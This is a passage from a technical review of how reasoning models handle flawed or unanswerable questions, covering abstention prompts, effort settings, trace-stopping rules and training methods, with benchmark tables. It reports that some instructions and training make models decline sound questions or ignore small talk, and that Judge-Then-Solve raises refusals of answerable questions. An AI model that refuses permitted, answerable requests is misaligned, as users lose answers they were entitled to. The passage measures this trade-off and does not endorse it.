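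Long traces and low abstention probably have partly separate causes. OpenAI's o1 wrote 838 tokens on Fan and colleagues' incomplete grade-school problems and 348 on the complete ones. But it abstained on 55.7% of the incomplete problems, more often than any other model tested. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain why.

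## Prompting remedies and their limits

Users can't change a model's training, but they can change its prompt and settings. One simple remedy is to tell the model it may say when a question has no answer. This helps with many faulty questions, but it can also make the model dismiss valid ones.

### Permission to say that a question has no answer

In *DNR Bench* ("DNR" stands for "Don't Reason"), Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on 150 prompts that a person can usually deal with in a sentence. They wrote the first prompts by hand, had GPT-4o write more like them, and reviewed the results.

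| Category | Prompts | Example | Expected response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary reference | 25 | Change the code "above", when there is no code | Point out that the code is missing |
| Indifferent | 25 | A cousin's friend is modelling a black hole. How are you? | Answer the casual question |
| Flawed maths | 25 | Put 15 students into equal groups of 4 with none left over. How many groups? | Explain that this is impossible |
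| Redundant | 25 | Someone takes various steps and turns near a fridge. What was in the fridge? | Decline to answer |
| Unanswerable | 50 | A child runs a concert stall near a certain road. What colour were the stage curtains? | Explain that the information is missing |

Each model answered the prompts under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the question. In the second, it also saw an instruction to say so if the question couldn't be answered from the information given, was unsolvable or incorrect, or didn't ask for anything. The third added a request to avoid unnecessary reasoning.

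The table shows the percentage of correct responses within 1,000 tokens, first without the instruction and then with it.

| Category | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary reference | 72 → 96 | 96 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 24 → 96 |
| Indifferent | 84 → 8 | 80 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 20 |
| Flawed maths | 16 → 68 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 76 | 20 → 28 |
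| Redundant | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 76 | 4 → 48 |
| Unanswerable | 42 → 98 | 12 → 82 | 0 → 20 | 4 → 56 |

R1's scores of zero probably mean that it was still reasoning after 1,000 tokens, since its reasoning counts towards the limit. The scores therefore measure speed as well as judgement. With the instruction and no token limit, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o. With a 1,000-token limit, o3-mini at high effort scored no more than 12% in any category, even with the instruction.

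The instruction reduced overthinking considerably, but reasoning models still wrote 2 to 20 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, compared with up to 70 times as many without it.

In one of the flawed maths problems, a recipe needs 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, and the frosting uses 70 mL. The question is how much goes into the glaze. The batter leaves 80 mL, so an equal split would give the frosting 40 mL, not 70.

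R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the conflict almost immediately. It considered whether the split might be unequal, reread the problem, and went on to generate more than 29,000 tokens. With the instruction, it gave a correct response within 2,760 tokens. Both 40 mL, if the split is equal, and 10 mL, if the frosting uses 70 mL, are reasonable answers, and the recipe doesn't show which number is wrong. Permission to report the conflict probably helped because the model no longer had to pick one answer. But 2,760 tokens is still a lot for this problem and exceeds the limit used in the table.

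The request to avoid unnecessary reasoning made little further difference. In an earlier version of their paper, Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025) report that R1 improved from 76% to 96% on flawed maths but only from 20% to 22% on unanswerable questions, and that R1-Distill-Llama-70B got worse in all five categories. Each prompt accounts for 4 percentage points in the smaller categories, so several of these changes come from one or two prompts.

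### How the instruction hides a question

The instruction's main side effect, seen with the "indifferent" prompts, is that it can keep models from answering casual questions. One of these prompts describes an astrophysicist modelling how a rotating black hole bends light, and ends by asking how everything is going on the model's end. Without the instruction, GPT-4o commented briefly on the physics and said things were going well. With it, GPT-4o replied that the message contained no question, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the casual question but said it couldn't meaningfully answer it.

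GPT-4o's score in this category fell from 84% to 8%, probably because it took too literally the part of the instruction about prompts that don't ask for anything. "How's everything going?" is small talk rather than a request for a solution. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's score, in contrast, rose from 16% to 44%, perhaps because the instruction discouraged it from trying to solve the physics problem.

This is also the only one of the five categories in which the prompt contains a question the model should answer rather than decline in some way. A model that replied "This can't be answered" to every prompt would probably pass 125 of the 150, or 83%, about the same as the 82% average for the engineers and researchers who answered a sample of the prompts. So DNR Bench provides little evidence about how often the instruction makes models decline sound questions.

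Its standard for a correct response is also too narrow in places. On unanswerable questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, has to reject any response that makes an assumption. It accepts only responses that say the answer is unknown or can't be determined, so a reply that only asked for the missing fact might fail, although the judge does accept a request for the missing material when the prompt contains an imaginary reference. On redundant prompts, the model is supposed to say that the question doesn't require an answer, but most people asked what was in the fridge would say "I don't know", which seems better.

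The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers on 85% of human responses, but on only 70% of those the researchers marked as wrong. The figure of 70 times as many tokens applies to prompts that the researchers designed to produce this effect. They tested their first prompts on several models and looked for cases where a reasoning model wrote much more than a conventional one. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because the prompts and the judge stayed the same.

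### Rewriting the request

A better remedy for an ambiguous question is to remove the ambiguity. "Add 6 and 4, then halve the result" has only one reading, and its answer is 5. In Tao and colleagues' search tasks, models that completed about 40% of the unclear versions completed 70% to 80% of the clear ones.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compares eleven ways of describing the same programming tasks. One task was to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The original bug report led to a working fix 47% of the time at low effort and 99% of the time at high effort. The ten other descriptions, which were more structured, averaged 99.6%. Either a clearer request or more reasoning therefore fixed the problem, so someone who writes a good description may be able to use a lower effort setting. However, this was one of five tasks, and most of the others had success rates near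 100% regardless of wording.

Rewriting the question works only if the user notices that the wording is unclear. A model could rewrite it automatically, but it would first have to choose an interpretation, so the deliberation might move to the rewriting step.

Another option is to ask the model to state the most likely reading in one line and then answer the question on that basis. For "What is half of 6 plus 4?", it might reply "Halving only the 6 gives 7." The user can see the assumption and correct it. This works when a question has one likely reading and a wrong answer would do little harm. It doesn't work when a number is missing, because no value is most likely. R1 stated its assumption of a 25% discount on Kyle's book, but the resulting price of $26 was still useless.

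No study described here tests that instruction on ambiguous wording. The nearest evidence is in *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026). Bogdan asked seven models to reason in a set number of steps, from none to about 15, or with no limit. Some questions had no settled answer, such as how to decide which of two patients should get the only ventilator, while control questions had definite answers. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the unsettled questions but caused no such drop on the controls.

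This supports committing early when further thought can't settle a question. But the unsettled questions were forecasts, dilemmas and similar problems, not sentences with two meanings. "Accuracy" on an ethical dilemma also depends heavily on the scoring rules. The effect was less certain in the two most advanced models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

### Token limits in the prompt

Users can also ask for a short trace, for example by stating a maximum number of tokens. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested such a prompt on Qwen3-14B with multiple-choice questions. It shortened the typical trace by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. When the limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median trace on hard science questions grew from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the tightest limit.

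The model seems to have treated the limit as a general request to be brief. Plainly asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better. On 500 questions from a broad test of knowledge, this request reduced the median length of the reasoning trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. When Carlon and colleagues stopped the model after 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with the request and 59.7% without it. At 2,048 tokens, the difference was one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

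A second problem is that the user has to choose the token budget. *E1*, a method for training models to follow effort settings, is motivated by the objection that users must know a problem's difficulty in advance to set an absolute budget. A thousand tokens is far too many for "7 + 5 =" and may be far too few for a competition problem. A program can enforce a budget by stopping the reasoning trace, but the user still has to choose it.

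### Switching the trace off

Some models let users switch off the reasoning trace. In Qwen3, Raschka explains, the software inserts an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues with the answer. Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen3 on some examples with full reasoning sections and others with empty ones, so the model learned to respond both ways.

Turning off the reasoning trace is a good option for simple sums, since direct answers to them are nearly always right, but it lowers accuracy on harder problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.1% with its trace on and 53.0% with it off. The average response fell from 8,728 tokens to 1,943, which is still long and suggests that the model did some of its working in the answer instead.

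Whether switching off the reasoning trace helps with an unclear question probably depends on what is wrong with the question. It may help when a number is missing, but a model that answers immediately could miss a contradiction like the one in the milk recipe.

### How developers train effort settings

Effort settings such as "low", "medium" and "high" give users more choice than an on-off switch. The setting often reaches the model as text in the prompt, but it works because the developer trained the model to respond to that text. Raschka describes two main methods for this training.

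The first changes the reward during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its Inkling model with the requested effort in the prompt and a different cost per token for each level. The company hasn't published the exact formula, but the general form is:

R = R_accuracy − λ(e) · n

Here n is the number of tokens, e is the requested effort, and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that effort. At low effort, λ might be 0.00001, enough to discourage the check described earlier, which used 1,000 tokens to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.1 percentage points. At high effort, λ might be a hundredth of that, and the same check would be worthwhile.

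The second method is fine-tuning on examples that pair each effort label with responses of the desired length. To train the medium setting of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, NVIDIA used traces that GPT-OSS-120B generated at medium effort, then continued with reinforcement learning.

Some developers train a separate model for each effort level and combine them by distillation. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3, training nine specialist models, one for each of three effort levels in each of three areas. ThinkDial (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is an open recipe whose medium mode halves the number of tokens with less than a 10% loss in performance.

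DeepSeek-V4's highest effort setting adds an instruction to the prompt to use maximum effort and take no shortcuts, but DeepSeek also trained the model for that setting with a longer context and a smaller length penalty. Copying the text of an effort setting into another model's prompt would therefore not have the same effect.

Lowering the reasoning effort setting mainly makes a model stop sooner. Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces from two GPT-OSS models with high-effort traces cut to the same length. The lower-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate, largely because they had already reached a conclusion. High-effort traces could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

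For unclear questions, stopping sooner saves tokens without necessarily improving the response. Bamgbose and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on DNR Bench at three effort settings.

| Category | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary reference | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| Indifferent | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| Flawed maths | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Redundant | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Unanswerable | 14% | 16% | 12% |

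Outside the indifferent category, the effort settings differ by at most two prompts. The model was bad at recognising unanswerable questions at every setting. This is unsurprising, since a penalty per token, like Kimi K3's token budget, does not reward abstaining. Lower effort may even make a model less likely to ask for clarification, as it did for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in Tao and colleagues' search tasks.

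### Adaptive reasoning

Many current models also adjust their reasoning to the question. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra lists effort values from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says the models also reason adaptively. Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as always on for Claude Fable 5.2, and users can't set a token budget by hand. The model determines when and how much to think, and the effort setting controls how deeply. Users of Claude Opus 5 can switch thinking off at high effort or below, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

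An effort setting guides how much a model reasons but doesn't impose a strict limit. *Thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' documentation for Inkling, warns that a larger value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response to any particular question.

Omitting the effort setting also has different effects in different models. Moon (2026) found in *The Price of Thinking* that GPT-5.6 defaulted to medium effort. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 default to high effort, but Opus 4.8 doesn't think unless the user switches thinking on. Two models compared at their defaults may therefore be using different amounts of reasoning.

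In principle, adaptive reasoning is the right remedy for questions like "7 + 5 =", because the model can skip the trace without the user having to decide anything. It works only if the model correctly estimates how much reasoning a question needs. Moon sent Sonnet 5 one competition problem five times at high effort. Some calls returned wrong answers for $0.0006 each, and one returned a correct answer for $0.39, about 600 times as much. When Moon omitted the effort setting, all five answers were cheap and wrong. Moon picked this problem after seeing the results, and Sonnet 5 answered 92% of the calls correctly overall, so the example shows only that such mistakes happen.

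Unclear questions can make a model think too long. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to put more effort into harder problems. On DNR Bench it still averaged more than 2,000 tokens, about ten times as many as GPT-4o, and recognised only 22% of the unanswerable questions. Bamgbose and colleagues did not test the newer adaptive models, which may do better.

### Costs that vary between models and runs

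Reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning model's response, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). The choice of model can therefore affect the cost more than the prompt does.

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same questions and compared the actual costs with the list prices. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. In a later version with more tasks, the share was about a third. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens to solve one clearly worded problem about the chance of winning a lottery, and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Gemini 3 Flash is much cheaper per token, but its answer cost two and a half times as much.

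A 12% to 17% saving from a token limit in the prompt is small compared with the differences between models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

The same model can also vary a lot on the same question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran three models on a set of competition problems, six times per problem. On average, the longest trace had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case 9.7 times as many. This makes it easy to misjudge a prompt from a single trial. If someone adds "be brief" and the next trace is half as long, the instruction may not be the cause.

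The milk recipe example calls for the same caution. The trace without the instruction was more than ten times as long as the response with it, which is slightly more than the largest chance difference that Chen, Zhang and colleagues observed. Smaller distilled models like the one in that example are more prone to loops, so the lengths of their responses may vary even more. The averages over all 150 prompts are much better evidence that the instruction works.

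Moon's main experiment shows how hard small effects are to interpret. Sonnet 5 cost about 15% more per call when Moon explicitly requested high effort than when Moon omitted the setting, even though high effort is the documented default. Moon repeated each of 30 problems five times, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But Moon always ran the explicit request first, so the order or some short-term change in the service could be responsible.

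### What the user has to know in advance

Users can write a prompt that addresses a specific fault in a question only if they have noticed the fault. Someone who realises that the discount on Kyle's book is missing will add the discount rather than write an instruction about missing discounts. Such prompts therefore don't help the users who need them most, who haven't noticed anything wrong.

A developer can avoid this problem by adding a general instruction to every prompt, but the instruction then also applies to sound questions. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions, 100 of which lack a fact, and the instruction raises the number of these faulty questions that the model flags from 20 to 80, an improvement of 60. If it also makes the model decline 1% of the 9,900 sound questions, 99 people lose an answer. If both mistakes are equally serious, the instruction does more harm than good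 once it makes the model decline more than about 0.6% of sound questions. Detecting an effect that small would take thousands of sound questions, and DNR Bench has only 25.

More specific wording might reduce these mistakes. Removing the part about prompts that don't ask for anything would probably restore most of GPT-4o's replies to small talk. But every other part of the instruction depends on the model's judgement of the question. An instruction to flag ambiguity, for example, would have worked badly with GPT-4o, which judged 62% of Su and Cardie's clear questions to be ambiguous.

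## Stopping rules and training models to judge the question first

Instead of relying on the wording of a prompt, developers can use a program that monitors the reasoning trace as the model writes it and ends the trace when the text suggests that the question is flawed. This form of early stopping works even on models that the developer can't retrain. Developers who can retrain the model can also teach it to decide whether a question has an answer before looking for one.

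### Counting expressions of doubt

Reasoning traces often contain a statement that a fact is missing, but the model continues anyway. Xie and colleagues use these statements as a signal to stop. To find which phrases to look for, they took 200 grade-school problems and deleted everything except the final question from each. For example, one shortened problem kept the question of how much money a woman makes each day at the farmers' market but not the sentences about her ducks and the price of eggs. Four models generated traces for both the original and shortened problems, and a classifier learned which sequences of two to four words distinguished the two sets.

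The classifier picked out 740 sequences as useful, but most were uninformative fragments such as "play words". Xie and colleagues kept 102 that express impossibility ("cannot determine"), speculation about the asker ("perhaps intended") or missing information ("not specify"). They left out more general phrases built around "maybe" or "wait". Fan and colleagues had found that such words appear more often when a fact is missing, but the words are also common in ordinary reasoning. Adding the "wait" phrases made the rules stop a larger number of sound traces on some tests.

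A program then counts occurrences of the 102 phrases and checks the count every 250 tokens. Its baseline count comes from the same model's traces on sound questions only (200 in the main experiments), so nobody has to predict how users' questions will go wrong.

Xie and colleagues propose two rules for deciding when the count is too high. The renewal rule compares it with the count one would expect on a sound question. Let N_t be the number of phrases up to token t, μ the mean gap between phrases in the sound traces, and σ the standard deviation of those gaps:

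Z_t = (N_t − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200 tokens. By token 1,000, a sound trace should contain about 1,000/200 = 5 phrases, and the denominator is √5, or about 2.24. If a trace contains 12 phrases by then, Z is (12 − 5)/2.24, or about 3.1.

The threshold depends on the number of checks, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 planned checks and an overall error rate of 5%, each check may have an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. This corresponds to a threshold of about 2.8. The program stops the trace because its Z exceeds that threshold. With 11 phrases, Z would be 2.7, which is below the threshold, and the trace would continue.

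The calculation is only approximate. It assumes that the checks are independent, but each count includes all the earlier ones.

The Maxwise rule makes fewer assumptions. It uses the density of phrases, N_t/t. For each of n sound traces, the developer records the highest density at any check, sorts these n values from lowest to highest, and takes the k-th as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

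With 200 traces and α = 5%, k is 191, so at most nine of the sound traces exceed the threshold. If a new sound question comes from the same population as those 200, the probability of stopping its trace is at most 5%.

The two rules can disagree early in a trace. Suppose the Maxwise threshold is 1 phrase per 100 tokens, and a trace has 3 phrases in its first 250 tokens. That is 1.2 phrases per 100 tokens, so the Maxwise rule stops the trace. The renewal rule, with the same numbers as before, would need 5 phrases to stop the trace at that point, because it allows for how much counts vary in short texts.

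### How often the rules stop the right traces

Xie and colleagues tested both rules and a simple length limit on 12 open models. They set all three using grade-school problems, aiming for 5% false stops. The table shows the percentage of traces each method stopped, first for ill-posed questions and then for sound ones.

| Questions | Renewal rule | Maxwise rule | Length limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
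| Grade-school problems | 69.8 / 3.8 | 70.9 / 5.4 | 32.2 / 4.5 |
| Simpler arithmetic problems | 46.8 / 2.9 | 48.7 / 5.5 | 8.6 / 0.6 |
| Competition problems | 71.2 / 1.1 | 73.4 / 3.2 | 61.5 / 20.7 |
| High school and college mathematics | 66.4 / 0.8 | 75.3 / 2.6 | 39.9 / 12.9 |

On ill-posed questions, the renewal rule saved 38% to 63% of the tokens and the Maxwise rule saved 41% to 70%. Both rules did worst on the simpler arithmetic problems, where many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. This failure matters little for overthinking because those traces were already short.

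The length limit caught fewer than a third of the ill-posed grade-school problems. It would have caught most of them if ill-posed questions always led to longer reasoning. Xie and colleagues conclude that some models don't write longer traces for ill-posed questions, and that length is an unreliable signal.

This is compatible with the large average increase that Fan and colleagues found for R1. Traces over the limit were still about seven times as common for ill-posed grade-school problems as for sound ones. If a third of a model's traces grow from 1,200 tokens to 6,000 and the other two-thirds stay at 1,200, the average more than doubles, to 2,800.

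The phrase-counting rules depend on which phrases a model writes. On the grade-school problems, the renewal rule stopped 92% of Qwen3-8B's ill-posed traces but only 30% of those from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. A better list of phrases would probably not help much, because a classifier trained on labelled traces from the test questions did only moderately better on mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the renewal rule stopped only 25%. Some of those questions could be answered without their context, but when Xie and colleagues removed such cases from a sample of 50, the rule still stopped only 28%.

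Prompts seem almost useless compared with these rules. Xie and colleagues tried one prompt that told models to answer only if confident and another that asked them to criticise unreasonable problems. Models abstained on 0.5% to 15.5% of the ill-posed questions, depending on the prompt and the test.

The comparison is unfair to prompting. A prompt counted as successful only if the model abstained in its final answer, while a rule only had to stop the trace, leaving the developer to decide what happens next. The basic instructions also told models to put a final answer in a box, which encourages them to produce one. Neither prompt mentioned missing information, and a prompt that did mention it worked much better in the next study.

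### The gap between detecting a fault and abstaining

Gu and colleagues measure separately how often a model detects that information is missing and how often its final answer abstains. They tested two reasoning models on incomplete mathematics problems and on questions about history, science and medicine. Before further training, Qwen3-30B detected missing information in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%, or about 40% of the cases it had detected.

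The 52.9% detection rate is much lower than the 95.5% that Fan and colleagues reported for R1. They counted any paragraph that expressed a suspicion, whereas Gu and colleagues used more varied questions and judged whether the response as a whole detected the missing condition. By this stricter standard, failing to notice the missing condition is about as large a problem as failing to act on it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning helps with both. Gu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 for abstaining on ill-posed questions and answering sound ones correctly, and its abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. The paper gives the model's detection rate after this training as 77.8% in the text but 69.4% in the main results. Depending on which figure is right, the model still answered about 18% or 8% of the questions in which it had detected a fault.

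Judge-Then-Solve has the model decide at the start of its trace whether the question can be answered. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether that is enough, and writes either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". In one example, it has to work out how many slices of pizza are left after Jenny gives a third of the pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model notes that the total number of slices is missing, writes "UNANSWERABLE", ends the trace and tells the user what is missing.

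Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

R = R_format + R_consistency + R_task + R_length

The format part is 1 if the trace has the required structure, and the consistency part is 1 if the final response matches the judgment. The task part counts only if both conditions are met. The table leaves out the length part, which is always between -0.1 and 0.1.

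| Question | Judgment | Final response | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill-posed | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ill-posed | Answerable | Answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ill-posed | Answerable | Abstains | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound | Answerable | Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sound | Answerable | Wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sound | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

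The length term applies only to failures. When a model answers an ill-posed question, the term is 0.2(0.5 − L), where L runs from 0 for the shortest such failure in the batch to 1 for the longest, so it favours shorter reasoning. When a model fails on a sound question, the sign is reversed to favour longer reasoning.

These rewards determine the confidence threshold at which a model should decline to answer. Suppose the model assigns probability p to a question being ill-posed, and would solve it 90% of the time if it is sound. Without the length part of the reward, declining earns 3p + (1 − p) on average, and answering earns 2p + 2.9(1 − p). Declining is better if p is above about 66%.

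The third row of the table shows a weakness. A model that judges a question answerable and then discovers a contradiction halfway through the calculation scores 1 if it abstains, but about 2 if it answers anyway. For faults that appear only during the calculation, such as Zaid's −$200, the reward therefore encourages the behaviour the method is supposed to prevent. Gu and colleagues tested only questions with insufficient information, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

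### What judging first gains and costs

The prompt in the table below told the model to check whether it had all the necessary information, say if any was missing, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The last column covers well-posed questions, and the other columns cover ill-posed ones.

| Model | Method | Detects the fault | Abstains | Average tokens | Declines a sound question |
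| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 1.2% |
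| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 5.3% |

Gu and colleagues emphasise that their method turned over 99% of detected faults into abstentions, but the format requires a model to stop and abstain once it writes "UNANSWERABLE". The overall abstention rate is therefore a better measure. It improved greatly for the older R1 model, but Qwen3 gained only about nine percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning and seven over the prompt, and still missed 27% of the faults. The token savings were more consistent, with both models using about an eighth as many tokens as before.

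Judge-Then-Solve also makes the models decline more sound questions. In the earlier example, a service receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 lack a fact. With Judge-Then-Solve instead of the prompt, Qwen3 would decline about 7 more of those 100 questions and about 400 more of the sound ones. If answering an ill-posed question is as serious a mistake as declining a sound one, Judge-Then-Solve beats the prompt only when more than about 38% of questions are ill-posed for Qwen3, or about 17% for the R1 model. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal, which would lower both thresholds.

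The loss of accuracy on sound questions is also larger than the reported drop. The paper reports that Qwen3's correctness fell from 97.5% to 93.4%, but these figures seem to cover only the questions it answered. One intermediate version has a correctness of 89.0% and an answer rate of 76.8%, which would be impossible if correctness were measured over all questions. If declined questions count as failures, accuracy fell from 97.5% to about 88%.

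Gu and colleagues tested the effect on hard mathematics only for ordinary reinforcement learning. They gave both models 450 competition problems and counted how many each solved at least once in eight attempts. After training, Qwen3 solved two more problems and the R1 model five more. These gains are too small to show an improvement, but they suggest that the training did no serious harm. Qwen3's responses also shrank from about 44,000 tokens to 34,800. The full method might do worse on such problems because it makes models much more likely to decline.

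A check at the end of the trace could catch faults that a judgment at the start misses. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) have a model reconstruct the question from the finished trace alone, then compare the reconstruction with what the user asked. If R1's trace about Kyle's book assumes a 25% discount, the reconstructed question should mention that discount, and the mismatch is a reason to abstain. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 73% of cases, compared with 60% for the best alternative. The method saves no tokens on the trace because it starts after the reasoning has finished.

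### Ending traces on questions that have answers

Most methods for ending a trace early assume the question has a correct answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* estimates how well such methods could work if they always stopped at the best point. The study measures accuracy at every possible stopping point by probing for an answer 16 times at each one.

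| Strategy | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide beforehand whether to reason at all | 71.4% | 73% |
| Set a token limit for each question beforehand | 35.0% | 76% |
| Decide during each trace when to stop | 14.2% | 81% |

Accuracy with full reasoning was 72.3%. Each strategy can make any choice available to the one above it, so their order was guaranteed, and the size of the differences is more informative. Much of the possible saving comes from treating traces on the same question differently, which no setting chosen in advance can do.

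The 81% figure is probably too high even as a theoretical limit, because choosing the best of many stopping points favors points where the 16 answers did well by chance. With 4 answers per point instead of 16, the estimated accuracy lost through overthinking was 11.1 percentage points instead of 9.0, so using more than 16 might lower it further. One published method for each strategy fell short of the corresponding limit.

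In practice, early-stopping methods often stop too soon. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several on mathematics and science questions. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

| Method | How it ends the trace | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Lets the model finish | 67.6% | 6,814 |
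| NoThinking | Skips the trace | 59.7% | 3,462 |
| Dynasor-CoT | Asks for trial answers and stops when they agree | 55.0% | 1,857 |
| DEER | Asks for trial answers and stops when the model is confident | 72.5% | 5,902 |
| Guan and colleagues' method | Stops when uncertainty rises sharply | 75.5% | 6,280 |

Dynasor-CoT saved the most tokens but lost 12.6 percentage points of accuracy. Guan and colleagues' method gained almost eight points but saved only 8% of the tokens. It measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which tends to be highest at words such as "wait" and "but". It stops the reasoning when the average uncertainty over the last 512 tokens is more than twice the average over the whole trace so far.

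That ratio works poorly when a question omits a fact needed to answer it. If a model expresses doubt from the second paragraph onwards, its average uncertainty is high from the start, so the ratio could stay close to 1 and never trigger a stop. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a trace with traces on other questions instead of with its own beginning. If a question has no answer, rules that stop a model once it is confident in an answer may let it run until it is out of tokens, or stop it when it becomes confident in an invented number.

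### Training models to write shorter traces

Training can make a model stop sooner without an outside program, though the methods that Dang and colleagues tested did not remove the relative influence of the first guess. Such training is difficult in practice because reasoning models rarely produce short traces to reward. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 500 responses to one problem, and almost none were under 1,000 tokens.

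The researchers therefore created short examples by cutting the model's own reasoning traces short and making it answer at once. In a pilot test, cutting traces in half preserved about three quarters of the correct answers. During training, every correct response earned a length reward, which was largest for the shortest correct response to a question and smallest for the longest. On olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 46.3% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points.

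In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question and found that response length affected accuracy mainly on questions that a model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. On those, accuracy was highest near the typical length of a correct response, so shorter responses are not always better.

They also found that a plain length penalty can backfire. Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter and then longer again, mainly because its wrong responses grew. The researchers suspect that the penalty eventually damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

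Their alternative, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to favour short or long responses. It splits 16 responses into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy:

r = y + d · L/L_max

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the response's length, and L_max is the maximum length. The value of d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is more accurate, and 0 if they are equally accurate, in which case length has no effect on the reward.

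CARE reduced Qwen3-4B's average response length from 11,078 tokens to 6,907 and raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4%. However, ordinary GRPO with the same data also reduced the average length, to 7,767 tokens. Training capped responses at 6,144 tokens, which probably explains part of the reduction under both methods.

If all 16 responses to "7 + 5 =" are correct, the halves are equally accurate, so CARE does nothing to shorten a 900-token trace. Han and colleagues' reward would still favour a 40-token response over it. Neither reward helps on a question with a missing fact if every response counts as wrong, because Han and colleagues' method then gives no length reward and CARE sets d to 0.

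### Malformed questions that do have an answer

None of these studies tested answerable questions with typos or broken syntax. They measured how often the methods wrongly stop or decline on ordinary, correctly written questions, so the methods' effects on a question like "Waht is 7 pluss 5" can only be inferred from how they work.

A rule that stops the trace when the model is confident suits this question best. The trial answers would be 12 from the beginning, so the rule should end the trace almost immediately. For "What is half of 6 plus 4?", the trial answers might alternate between 7 and 5, and the trace would continue until they settled.

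Counting phrases of doubt is riskier. Xie and colleagues' list includes "user intended", which is a natural thing to write about a typo, so a model that deliberates over the spelling for several hundred tokens could trigger the rule. If the developer has the program reply "I don't know", the user misses out on an easy answer. If the program instead makes the model answer at once, the user gets 12, but someone whose question is missing a fact may get an invented number.

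A better policy might be to have the model write one line that either gives an answer and the assumption behind it or names the missing fact. This has some indirect support, because the models that Liu and colleagues interrupted often abstained correctly instead of guessing.

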